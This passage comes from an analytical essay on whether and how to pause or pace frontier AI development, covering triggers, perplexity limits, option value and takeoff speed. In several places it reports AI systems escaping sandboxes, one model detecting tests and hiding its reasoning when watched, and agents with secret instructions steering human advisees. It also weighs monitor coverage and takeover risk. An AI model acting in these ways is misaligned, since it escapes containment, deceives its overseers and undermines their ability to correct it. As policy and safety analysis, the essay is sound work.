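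In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still opposes a pause. He calls it infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they couldn't. Thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks developers can build it safely or how he would find out that he was wrong. Thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that every relevant country joined. The answer would show whether Amodei's main disagreement with advocates of a halt is about enforcement or about the danger itself.

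### Four ways to slow a company

Gan describes the AI Futures Project's four options for pacing a frontier company and what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one.

| Option | Example of the rule | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its computing power, and the research it publishes |
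| Lag | AI research uses only models that are at least nine months old | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk cap | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as judged by outside assessors |

The minimum shares leave 5 percent of a company's computing power for capability research, compared with 50 percent in Gan's full-speed scenario. By his square-root rule, this tenfold cut would reduce research speed to about a third. But computing power quadruples every year, so after about 20 months, 5 percent would equal what the company used for capability research before the rule. Regulators would have to keep raising the minimum shares to prevent research from returning to its old speed.

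The risk cap is closest to what people want to limit, but nobody can measure existential risk the way an inspector can count chips. If one assessor put a company's monthly risk at 0.5 percent and another at 2 percent, they would disagree about whether the company had breached the cap. The cap also applies to each company separately. If three companies stayed exactly at the cap for a year, the cumulative hazard would be 0.36 and the probability of catastrophe about 30 percent.

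Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very short version of the lag, although the company can still use a new model for safety work during it. Amodei said the wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds two weeks absurdly short. He compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h who needs to stop but offers to slow down to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI will go through six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off before it reaches a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months, close to his "extra year or two".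 Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep using older models to improve the next one during each wait. Häggström's criticism is therefore right about the experiment but weaker against the law Amodei proposes.

### How to build a trigger

Holden Karnofsky described a common form of trigger in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delay development or deployment if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company might have to show that it could keep people from stealing or misusing the model. Someone who thinks such a model is decades away can easily agree to the promise, because they don't expect anyone to have to act on it soon.

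A usable trigger needs an observable indicator, a threshold, someone to judge whether a model has reached that threshold, and a response prepared in advance. If any of these is missing, people will have to negotiate it during the emergency.

People who agree to have a trigger may still disagree about where to set it, because the best level depends on how likely a takeoff is. The pause considered earlier loses 6 points after a false alarm and gains 34 during a takeoff. Suppose a sensitive trigger would go off in 90 percent of takeoffs and in 30 percent of situations without one, while a strict trigger would go off in 60 percent and 5 percent. For someone who thinks a takeoff is 10 percent likely, the strict trigger is better, with an expected gain of 1.8 points against 1.4. For someone who thinks it is 20 percent likely, the sensitive trigger is better, by 4.7 points to 3.8.

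On 22 November Pachocki proposed using a model's perplexity as an indicator. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next token in a text. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values mean better predictions. If it uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 40 percent on average (using the geometric mean), and 0.69 means about 50 percent.

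The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities OpenAI saw emerge as the score fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91. After an upgrade, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a set limit until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

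Perplexity has serious problems as a common limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their scores look better. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log score of 90. If the first divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 130, their scores per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The first looks like GPT-4, while the second seems to be entering the range Pachocki considers dangerous. Developers could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would also need a common test. OpenAI's figures come from a sample of its own internal code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

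Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. Thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore not have taken effect when reasoning models greatly expanded what AI could do. Pachocki does say the limits should also use other measurements.

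Pachocki has offered a promising indicator for one kind of progress, but the rest of the trigger is still mostly undefined. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he did not say exactly what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. He has not set a level or a firm condition for resuming, and the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit.

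### Do triggers bind?

The record of voluntary commitments is discouraging. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in 2023. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

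A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause could raise the risk if it hands the lead to a less careful rival. But when two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so under this rule neither would pause, however dangerous their models became. Such a promise is weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to take risks.

A company can also keep its promise while deciding that a model hasn't reached the threshold. Anthropic's two November filings conflicted partly over whether to count expected future models, and an independent judge should make that kind of choice.

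Embedded evaluators could become such judges. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Thezvi thinks the idea is excellent but says companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that companies could manipulate their risk reports. Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law and another that it treats as its real policy. Evaluators who can report a breach but can't stop a training run make it more embarrassing for a company to break its promises, which is useful but may not be enough.

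The White House accord of September 2026 has similar limits. Six technology leaders agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board committees on safety, but no court can enforce the agreement, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". Altman argues that discussing perplexity could help companies develop the safety standards they promised under the accord. It may, but agreeing to develop standards doesn't require anyone to stop when a model fails them.

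Developers do sometimes stop training. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Governments have also forced delays. Fortune reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after US officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. The model's capabilities served roughly as an indicator, the officials as the judge, and the delay as the response. But the officials relied on a recent precedent rather than a threshold published in advance, so other companies could only guess what would trigger the next order.

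Amodei and Pachocki both accept that voluntary promises aren't enough. Pachocki wants to turn policies like Anthropic's into mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. OpenAI has also said that developers should have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough, before they continue frontier reinforcement-learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards). Under an ordinary trigger, work continues until somebody finds evidence of danger. This rule would instead put the burden of proof on the developer, so ambiguous evidence would count in favour of stopping.

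Amodei's outline for a US law would require risk assessments before training, internal use and release, and regulators could block a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Covering internal use would address the pre-deployment danger that Bostrom's model leaves out.

### Getting rivals to agree

Such a law could take a long time to pass, so Amodei wants companies to set standards together in the meantime. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same obstacle that Hashim does. In June, Scientific American quoted a sceptic who said Elon Musk would never slow down. But by September, Musk had backed Amodei's call, as had Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

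Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than agreeing on its terms. In October Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree on one would be hard. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Anthropic would begin by limiting how soon a new model can help build the next one, while OpenAI's leaders would limit how capable models become. The two approaches could work together, but companies that follow different rules can't easily tell whether a rival is keeping its commitments.

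An agreement with China is harder still. Americans are willing to slow down because they have a lead, and China has reason to refuse a deal that preserves it. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports tighter controls on the export of advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chinese critics see this as an attempt to keep their country behind. The state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

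The two governments have at least begun to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China–US AI Dialogue. Another exchange is due by November. In his November essay Amodei praised the incident channel. It could give both governments earlier warning of another escape like the one at OpenAI, but neither has announced what it would do in response.

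## Whether waiting brings knowledge in time to use it

A trigger is useful only if the evidence that sets it off appears while people can still respond. People who wait for firm evidence also need it to appear in time, and so does Bostrom, who saves most of the waiting for the end. Economists have studied similar decisions since the 1970s, mostly about land and the climate.

### The worth of keeping a choice open

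Suppose the owner of an old forest can clear it and earn 20. If left standing, the forest is equally likely to be worth 30 or nothing, and the owner will find out which next year. An owner who had to choose now, once and for all, would do better on average to clear the forest, since keeping it is worth an average of 15. An owner who waits can keep the forest if it is worth 30 and clear it if it is worth nothing, which brings in 25 on average. Waiting is therefore better as long as the year's delay costs less than 5.

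That 5 is the option value of leaving the forest alone. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that this value exists even for people who aren't averse to risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). A planner who replaces an uncertain value with its average, as in the first comparison above, will choose the irreversible option too often.

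For advocates of a halt, building superintelligence is like clearing the forest, because people who pause can still build it later. But the forest's owner gains from waiting only because the news arrives next year, and the option value would be zero if it never came.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

Precautions can be irreversible too. In *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities*, Charles Kolstad (1996) considered how strictly to control pollution before anyone knows how harmful it is. Cutting emissions early limits the build-up of greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but nobody can recover the money spent on cleaner equipment if the harm turns out to be mild. Robert Pindyck (2000) analysed the same two irreversibilities in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. Since one is a reason to act early and the other is a reason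 to wait, irreversibility alone doesn't determine when to act.

Kolstad also found that lasting pollution is a reason for extra caution only if people might later want to remove some of it, not just stop adding more. Something similar is true of AI. A company that regrets training a model can delete it if nobody else has a copy, but can't take it back once it has escaped or thousands of people have downloaded it. The worst outcomes, human extinction and a permanent loss of control, would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

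On the other hand, people who die during a pause can't benefit from cures that arrive after it, and a front-runner that gives up its lead may never regain it. Some pauses would also reshape the chip industry. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose a "hardwired pause" lasting a decade or more. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Governments would then phase out the older chips.

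This would make the pause hard to undo as well as hard to break. If researchers found after two years that the danger was small, chipmakers would have to start producing training chips again before development could fully resume. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who helped write the proposal, call for a "temporary but durable" stop in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The proposal would also let some research continue in internationally governed "scientific preserves", which would limit what people lose if the pause proves unnecessary.

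### A choice over two periods

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI development will cause a loss of 100 unless somebody stops it. Pausing now removes that danger but causes a loss of 4. The alternative is to continue for one period and stop only if a warning appears.

Let q be the chance that, if there is danger, people receive a warning in time and can act on it. Continuing then has an expected loss of

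0.2 × 100 × (1 − q) = 20(1 − q)

This is less than 4 only if q is above 80 percent. People who continue therefore need to be confident that they can stop later, even though they think there is probably no danger.

A warning is usable only if it arrives and people can still act on it. If a warning has a 0.9 probability of arriving, and people have a 0.8 probability of being able to act on it if it does, then q, the probability of a usable warning, is 0.72. Continuing then has an expected loss of 5.6, so pausing now is better. Someone who considered only the 0.9 would put the expected loss at 2 and continue. Because the two probabilities multiply, continuing can be the better choice only if both are above 80 percent.

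The required chance depends heavily on the credence in danger. For a credence p, it is 1 − 4/(100p).

| Credence in danger | Chance of a usable warning needed to justify continuing |
|---|---|
| 4% or less | none |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 92% |

The first row repeats the cost–loss ratio. At 4 percent or below, a pause isn't worthwhile even if no warning will ever come.

The example so far favors waiting because it assumes that a later pause causes no loss. If a later pause also causes a loss of 4, the required chance at a credence of 20 percent rises from 80 to 83 percent. If people would also pause in 10 percent of the cases without danger, it rises to 85 percent.

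If better preparation raised people's chance of being able to act from 0.8 to 0.9, q would be 0.81 and continuing would become slightly better than pausing now. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which thezvi reproduces in full, asks for this kind of preparation when it says that society may need "the option to buy time".

### Could a pause become permanent?

The example also assumes that a pause ends when people no longer need it. Some critics fear that a pause would become a permanent ban, as the one PauseAI proposes would if nobody could prove a model safe. Such proof may be impossible, because a model might hide its intentions. The longer a pause lasts, the larger the compute overhang grows and the more dangerous resuming development looks. People who dislike AI for other reasons, such as job losses, would also campaign to extend the pause.

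Some past moratoriums were lifted, and others became permanent. In 1974, biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and they resumed within a few years under safety guidelines. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors, intending to do so for three months. Those reactors never restarted, and the country closed its last ones in 2023.

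In the two-period example, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can cancel its advantage. With a q of 0.72, pausing is better than continuing by only 1.6. A permanent ban would do harm in the 80 percent of cases in which AI was safe. If that harm were 100, as bad as the catastrophe itself, a 2 percent chance of a permanent ban would cancel the advantage. If the harm were 20, the chance would have to be 10 percent.

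Bostrom has reason to put the harm near the top of that range. In his simplest model, people would lose an average of 1,400 years of life to extinction and 1,360 years, or 97 percent as much, to a permanent ban.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" beside those of regulating it too little. She also thinks a pause is unlikely to be permanent, because later generations won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say. She compares people who worry about never restarting to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

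Grace's reply is more convincing when applied to humanity as a whole than to people alive today. A 60-year ban would be a delay for humanity, but most of today's adults would die before it ended. Someone who gives much weight to future generations can therefore mostly accept her argument, while someone who counts only existing people can't.

The fear of a permanent ban is also hard to reconcile with the common objection that a pause could not hold. Critics can reasonably worry about both outcomes, but both can't be very likely. A pause with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year would have only an 8 percent chance of lasting 50 years.

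Some proposals would pause AI development for a planned period. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would halt frontier development for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Others would continue the pause until a condition is met. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt supports a moratorium until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Such a condition gives people something to work towards, but a few determined dissenters could prevent a consensus for decades.

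Anthropic accepted in June 2026 that a credible pause must specify what would end it and who would decide. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn complains that the company answered neither question, and asks, "A pause toward what, exactly?" A fixed end date that governments have to vote to extend would reduce the risk that a pause drifts into a ban, but it would also make it easier to resume development before anyone had solved the problem.

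### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why people so often regulate a technology badly. While it is new, they can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and daily habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the cars' most serious problem was the dust they raised from unpaved roads.

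In the two-period example, the dilemma means that one part of q, the chance that a clear warning has arrived, rises over time while the other part, the chance that people could act on it, falls. Suppose these chances are 30 and 95 percent early on, 70 and 80 percent later, and 95 and 30 percent later still. The chance of a usable warning is their product, which is about 29 percent at first, 56 percent in the middle and 29 percent at the end, so people who wait until they are almost certain do no better than people who had to decide at the beginning.

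These numbers are invented, and the dilemma describes a tendency that people can resist, so power doesn't have to fall as knowledge grows. Collingridge advised spending less effort on prediction and favouring technologies and decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply if they proved wrong. For AI, that supports limiting how much depends on any one model, and building the means to stop even before anyone agrees to use them. It also counts against pauses that would take years to reverse.

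### Scaling up and letting time pass

"Waiting" can mean letting AI development continue while waiting for evidence before pausing, or it can mean the pause itself. People learn from each stronger model if development continues, and learn as time passes without stronger models if it pauses. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call these learning by doing and learning by waiting, and use the distinction to argue for caps on the speed of development. Learning by doing may scale up a dangerous technology irreversibly, while learning by waiting delays the technology's benefits.

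The two methods answer different questions about AI.

| Question | Training stronger models | Letting time pass at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| Does each new model speed up research more than the last? | Yes, directly | No, because the loop stops |
| What dangerous abilities will the next model have? | Yes, but only once it exists | Very little |
| Why do today's models sometimes deceive and cheat? | Partly, by showing whether the behaviour persists | Yes, if researchers use the time |
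| How do today's models affect jobs, crime and politics? | Poorly, because new models arrive before the effects are clear | Yes |
| Will present safety methods work on superintelligence? | Only by extrapolation until it exists | Only through theory and small experiments |

A pause is thus a poor way to find out whether a takeoff was under way, because finding out requires letting the loop run for at least a while. A pause is much better for understanding models that already exist.

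Some effects appear only after people have used a powerful technology widely for a long time, so neither method alone would reveal them. Koh and Sanguanmoo also point out that later information can change the meaning of earlier results. If researchers discover in June that a model could recognise its safety tests, the tests it passed in January become much weaker evidence that it is safe.

In an extension of the model, waiting also gives people time to develop better safeguards and laws, which can make a dangerous technology safe. Making it safe is harder once it has been scaled up. A pause can therefore be worthwhile even if people never learn whether the original alarm was justified.

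### Do the important answers come too late?

Geoffrey Irving argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that people should pause now because the basic disagreements about AI safety won't be settled until it is too late to change course. Irving has worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, but doesn't claim that the figure is precise.

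Irving explained part of his reasoning in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast. All the evidence about whether safety methods work comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways, and he expects a "phase shift" when models become better than the people supervising them. Developers can try again when an experiment in making models more capable fails, because the result is just a weak model, but they may not get a second attempt if they fail badly enough at aligning a superhuman one.

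He gives an example from around 2022, when DeepMind had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. Sparrow was fairly good at this, but when the team also taught it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. Its good behaviour in one area had not carried over to another. But the team discovered this by training the model on something new, and nobody came to harm. The story therefore also illustrates learning by doing, and it supports Irving's conclusion only if the decisive failure comes in a system too powerful to correct.

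Amodei puts more trust in what researchers can learn from real systems, which is partly why he thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense. Bostrom goes further and expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can study AGI itself. Irving recalls that he and Amodei disagreed as early as 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI, about whether a model trained to behave well would continue to do so as it grew more capable. Amodei thought it would, and Irving was less sure.

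The history of the field supports Amodei on one point, since researchers could not have studied how AI agents escape from a test environment before any agent was able to. But stronger models may be harder to learn from. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told the model that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. The testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Real systems provide the most relevant evidence, but that evidence is less useful if the systems behave differently when they think they are being observed.

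A clear warning may not come first. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. They expect people to get used to each slightly more serious escape attempt, until one succeeds. In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, however, the journalist Garrison Lovely calls the July attack on Hugging Face the clearest warning so far. The attack persuaded several company heads to ask for a slower pace. But Marcus blamed it on a missing firewall, so even a dramatic event may not bring agreement about what to do.

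Irving's conclusion depends less on answers coming too late than the title of his essay suggests. In the two-period example, someone who puts the danger at 50 percent should pause unless the chance of a usable warning is above 92 percent, and few people are that optimistic. The claim that answers will come too late matters much more to someone who puts the danger at 10 percent. That person can justify continuing if the chance of a usable warning is 60 percent, but not if it is 40 percent.

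Researchers may also be able to learn about superintelligence without building it. Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, plans to use mathematics and small experiments to imitate the problems that arise when a model is smarter than its supervisors. He hopes to show that some training methods fail under particular conditions, so developers can abandon them before trying them on a superhuman model. This work could continue during a pause, though a small experiment might leave out whatever makes the real system dangerous.

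## Whether people will still be able to stop AI development later

In the two-period example, someone who puts the danger at 20 percent can justify continuing only if people are very likely to be able to act on a warning. Nobody has measured this ability directly, and it could grow or shrink as AI systems take over more of the research.

The September white paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-known warning that people will become less able to stop AI development. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion*). They say it may be too late to act once an explosion begins, mainly because legal and physical safeguards can take years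 to set up. They therefore want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence emerges.

Chan and colleagues say the window may close, but they don't estimate how likely that is. They also list reasons why people might have longer. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does in general. New technologies would still need slow experiments and new supply chains, and AI could also speed up safety research.

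### How much time a takeoff would leave

Chan and colleagues examine how fast a takeoff might be if AI did all AI research while computing power stayed fixed. If r, the return to research effort, is above 1, each improvement in software adds enough automated research to bring the next one sooner. The average of estimates from three areas of AI research suggests that each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before.

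If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be about three times as fast after a year and ten times as fast after 17 months. People who waited for a threefold speed-up before responding would have less than five months before it reached tenfold.

But r might be too low for this to happen. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent credible interval extends below 1, and progress would slow down if r were that low. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips.

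In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate a similar takeoff for the research group Forethought. Their simulations start when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant, assume that nobody pauses development, and draw the uncertain quantities at random. The table gives the share of simulations in which several years' worth of progress at recent rates happened within a short period.

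| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The two researchers trust these results to one significant figure at most. Still, about seven in ten of the simulations that fit three years of progress into one year fit it into just four months, so a government that needed six months to respond would have acted only after all of that progress had happened.

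Much of this speed comes from the initial jump. In the median case, the new AI systems immediately make software improve eight times as fast. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so the jump would bring four years of overall progress in a year, even if the pace never increased again. Their range for the jump is 2 to 32 times, which would bring 1 to 16 years of progress in a year, before allowing for any limits on software. The size of the jump therefore affects the time available to react at least as much as whether the loop can sustain itself does.

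A more gradual version of the model supports the same broad conclusion, but people would get more warning because research would already be speeding up before full automation. But in the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors accepted that their range for how far software can improve may be much too narrow. A wider range would make very dramatic takeoffs more likely. Davidson also helped write the September paper, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent.

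In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that capability can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time, the time from one model to its successor, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time never fell below three months, a 17-month takeoff would contain at most five or six generations, and people could refuse to start each new one.

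Training runs can take three months or more today, but developers can keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch. A legal minimum wait, like the one Amodei proposes, would keep the time between model generations from shrinking too far. But it would not limit how much better each model could be than the last. Ord warns that bigger jumps between models leave society less chance to learn from intermediate models.

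### Staff who can refuse

Employees can sometimes stop a project by refusing to work on it. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. A similar protest might achieve much less if AI could do the protesters' work.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues wrote *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The report finds that AI agents already do most of the research work and most of the reviewing, but people still set the overall direction and decide whether to start large training runs or release models.

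As long as AI agents need human input, a few people can hold up a great deal of work by stopping. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Stopping would have much less effect if agents could carry on without people. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, so people supply about 15 percent of the total. If half of them stopped work and the agents continued, total effort would fall by only 7 or 8 percent.

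Companies have a strong reason to automate the steps that still need people. By Amdahl's law, if AI does its share of a project almost instantly, the project becomes 1/h times as fast, where h is the fraction of the original time that people still need. Reducing h from 50 to 40 percent raises the speed from 2 to 2.5 times the original, while reducing it from 20 to 10 percent raises it from 5 to 10 times. The last human steps are therefore the most valuable to automate, so employees may keep most of their leverage until quite late and then lose it quickly.

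Pistillo and colleagues infer from statements by OpenAI and Clark that companies expect to hand over the last of these steps in 2027 or 2028. They may be reading too much into those statements, because a company could automate all of its research and still require a person to approve each new model.

### People who understand the work

People could also lose the knowledge they need to intervene. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and staff read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, Pistillo and colleagues infer that people review about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

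A tiny sample can be enough if monitors choose it well, so this number doesn't prove that people have lost control. The report cites more worrying evidence. A company admitted that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. In a trial, AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people they advised chose it 86 percent of the time. A legal requirement for a person's approval gives that person little leverage if the AI can usually get the approval.

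People can halt a training run without knowing how the model works, but they need to understand it to recognise when a halt is necessary and when it is safe to resume. Chan and colleagues expect people to lose both the expertise and the opportunities to find problems as they do less of the AI research. That seems likely, but the evidence so far is mostly about how much people review, not how much they know.

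### Better algorithms and open models

Limits on computing power may weaken even faster than MIRI's trend of threefold yearly improvement in algorithms implies. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, a more than sixfold gain each year. In their accelerating scenario, efficiency doubles nine times in 17 months, a gain of about 500-fold. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would then need about 200.

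That is probably too pessimistic about regulators' prospects, because some improvements work best at large scale. The transformer, for example, helps much more when developers use a lot of computing power. A discovery made in a huge data centre may therefore be much less useful to somebody with a few hundred chips.

MichaelDickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, fears that secret research will become easier as models improve, but secret researchers would still need chips for experiments. Pistillo and colleagues cite leading researchers who think that a company with a hundredth of the computing power of today's companies would probably progress more slowly than they do, even if it employed all the world's most brilliant people.

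Open-weight models also reduce leverage. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate from Epoch AI that these models are four months behind the best closed ones. If that holds for a dangerous ability, a government that takes six months to restrict the first model with that ability will act two months after people have begun downloading a similar one. It can still restrict further training, but it can't recall the copies.

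If the best closed models improved ten times as fast during a takeoff as they do today, the same four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at the present rate. Governments would still be unable to recall older models, but the most dangerous ones might exist only inside a few companies. Open developers might also copy new methods faster and shorten the lag, or they might fall further behind. One advantage of the spread of AI, according to Chan and colleagues, is that it could help prevent any single company or state from gaining overwhelming power.

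### Dependence and concentrated power

Investors already have a lot to lose from a halt. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier AI companies are spending a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined.

However, a hospital or bank that relies on today's models could keep using them during a halt in the development of new ones. The US government went further than most proposed pauses would when it forced Anthropic to disable two of its models in June. Dependence on AI at that point was therefore not yet great enough to prevent such an order.

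Military dependence on AI might be harder to overcome, because a country that stopped improving its systems would fear falling behind its rivals. A software takeoff could also turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which would give the leading state more reason to continue and its rivals more reason to threaten it. Nobody has measured how much these incentives would weaken a halt.

Power could also shift towards the owners of the best models. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect a takeoff driven by software alone to concentrate power in one country or company. If AI also sped up the design and manufacture of chips, more countries and industries would share the gains. Concentration would make a halt easier if the owners were willing to stop, because fewer people would have to agree than under a worldwide halt. If they were unwilling,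 a halt might be impossible to force on a company that could outthink its regulator.

### Windows that close before AI can help

Some people would leave these problems to future AI, arguing that if superintelligence turns out to be aligned, it can help people solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept this for some problems. For example, they see little point in searching harder for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better.

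The argument fails for problems that arise before AI can solve them. Dictators today need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. A loyal army of robots would remove that check, and a small group might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, people couldn't ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

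They also list setting precedents among the opportunities that end early. An early rule that governments may suspend AI research, for example, could be much easier to keep than to introduce once a few companies had become extremely powerful. Sometimes people can make an opportunity last longer. They suggest an agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System for now, which would let people decide first, with AI's help, how to govern it. A pause in AI research would serve much the same purpose.

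### What could make stopping easier

Public alarm could give people more power to stop AI development later. Failures to contain AI agents have already prompted several company heads to ask for a slower pace. Large job losses could increase political support for a halt.

That support could come too late. Chan and colleagues think companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has clear measures of success. A takeoff could then be well under way inside a few companies while most people's jobs were still safe.

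Governments might find the hardware easier to control. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher one day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. This estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. A government could not quickly stop 20 million people working around the world, but it could order the operators of a few very large data centres to shut them down.

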